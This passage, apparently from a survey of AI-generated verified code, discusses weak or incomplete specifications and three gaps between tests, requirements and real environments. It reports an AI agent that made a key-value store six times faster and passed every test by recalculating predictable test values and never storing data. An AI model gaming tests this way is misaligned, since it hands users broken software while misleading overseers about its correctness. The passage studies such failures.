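A program can also be correct while its specification is too weak to show it. Of 1,316 verified programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 passed further checks, including one that tested whether the postcondition rejected wrong answers.

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) also has language models write their own specifications, and measures how many of the user's requirements these cover. In one set-up with Kimi-K2.7-Code, the verifier accepted 71 of 100 C programs, but only 21 of those had a complete specification. For Python, the figures were 82 and 73. Specifications can also be flawed when humans are involved. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions to their benchmark, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations.

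### Three gaps

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) places these problems in a wider argument about what proof can achieve. It begins with an AI agent that had to make a key-value store faster. A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every test. The test program used predictable values, so the agent's version recalculated each value when asked and never stored anything.

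They distinguish the written requirements from what people want, and the assumed environment from the real one. This gives three gaps, shown here for a key-value store:

| Gap | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation gap | What the tests check and what the requirements say | No test replaces an existing value, and replacing one fails |
| Requirement gap | What the requirements say and what people want | No one wrote down that the store must keep whatever values users send |
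| Model gap | The assumed environment and the real one | The tests use predictable values, and real users do not |

A formal proof can close the evaluation gap because it covers every run that the assumed environment allows, but it cannot close the other two gaps. If the requirements only said that the store must return the right values in the test environment, someone could have proved the agent's version correct.

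Krentsel and colleagues use "model" to mean the assumptions about the environment, so their model gap is mainly the model-world gap. For example, a proof that a database survives a power cut may assume that the disk has saved data once it reports doing so, but some disks report this too early. Their model gap also covers the tools that turn source code into a running program.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the requirement gap and the model gap are closed in an open, changing world. People recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can state a rule against it, and they change their minds when they see a program in use. A program's surroundings also change, for instance when a new driver leaves it less memory. The researchers therefore want a second loop around the usual one of writing and checking. In this loop, people watch the deployed program, decide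 what is unacceptable and revise the requirements or assumptions, and then the AI writes and checks the program again.

How much the requirement gap matters depends on the task. The gap is small for sorting, which has a short, complete specification that won't change, but a delivery robot's duties are much harder to write down.

### Choosing between a model and a program

Bursuc and colleagues optimistically imagine a future in which verification is a built-in last step of compiling a program and people write only specifications. Much of the case for checking declarative models was that proofs about programs needed so much expert work. Tan reports that published verification projects often have three to ten lines of proof for each line of code, and that large ones often take years. If a language model can write the proof for a small function for 30 cents, that argument largely no longer applies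 to small functions.

Proofs that take little work to produce also help when a program changes after it has been verified, as happened with the Remote Agent. An AI system can attempt the proof again after every change, and if the proof no longer works, the developers find out at once. They also don't have to decide which details to leave out of a model.

However, the results so far cover a limited range of programs. Ganguly and colleagues used single functions without shared state. Ye and colleagues say their repositories mainly lack concurrent or time-dependent protocols, because these were hard to carry over into Lean projects of moderate size. The Remote Agent deadlocked in this kind of code. A model checker can explore the possible orders of events before a program exists, without anyone supplying an invariant.

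Verifying a generated program still requires a model of its surroundings. A proof that a robot never hits an obstacle has to describe how the robot moves, whether a person or an AI writes the controller. PAT-Agent shows that language models also make such descriptions less work to write, so both checking declarative models and generating verified programs are becoming easier.

The sceptical case is that writing the specification is also hard, and in nearly all the benchmarks above, the language model received a finished one. Tan gives an example from mathematics, where a team of experts needed a month to state one theorem in Lean before anyone could prove it. Krentsel and colleagues expect human judgement and realistic testing to become the main bottlenecks as programs become easier to produce. If they are right, easier proof will lead to many more verified programs, but not to a matching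 increase in people able to judge whether the specifications are correct.

Generating a program with its proof now looks like the better choice for a small sequential component with an exact specification, such as a sorting routine or a parser. A declarative model remains useful for several interacting processes, or for a machine that moves among people, and AI can write verified components to go with it.

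When proofs are easy to produce, they can also help people find bad specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that no program could meet a given specification, or that a set of specifications contradicted each other, and this exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. A similar check could find specifications that are too weak. Before relying on the sorting specification, an engineer could ask a language model for a useless program that satisfies it, and would probably get `b := []` within seconds.
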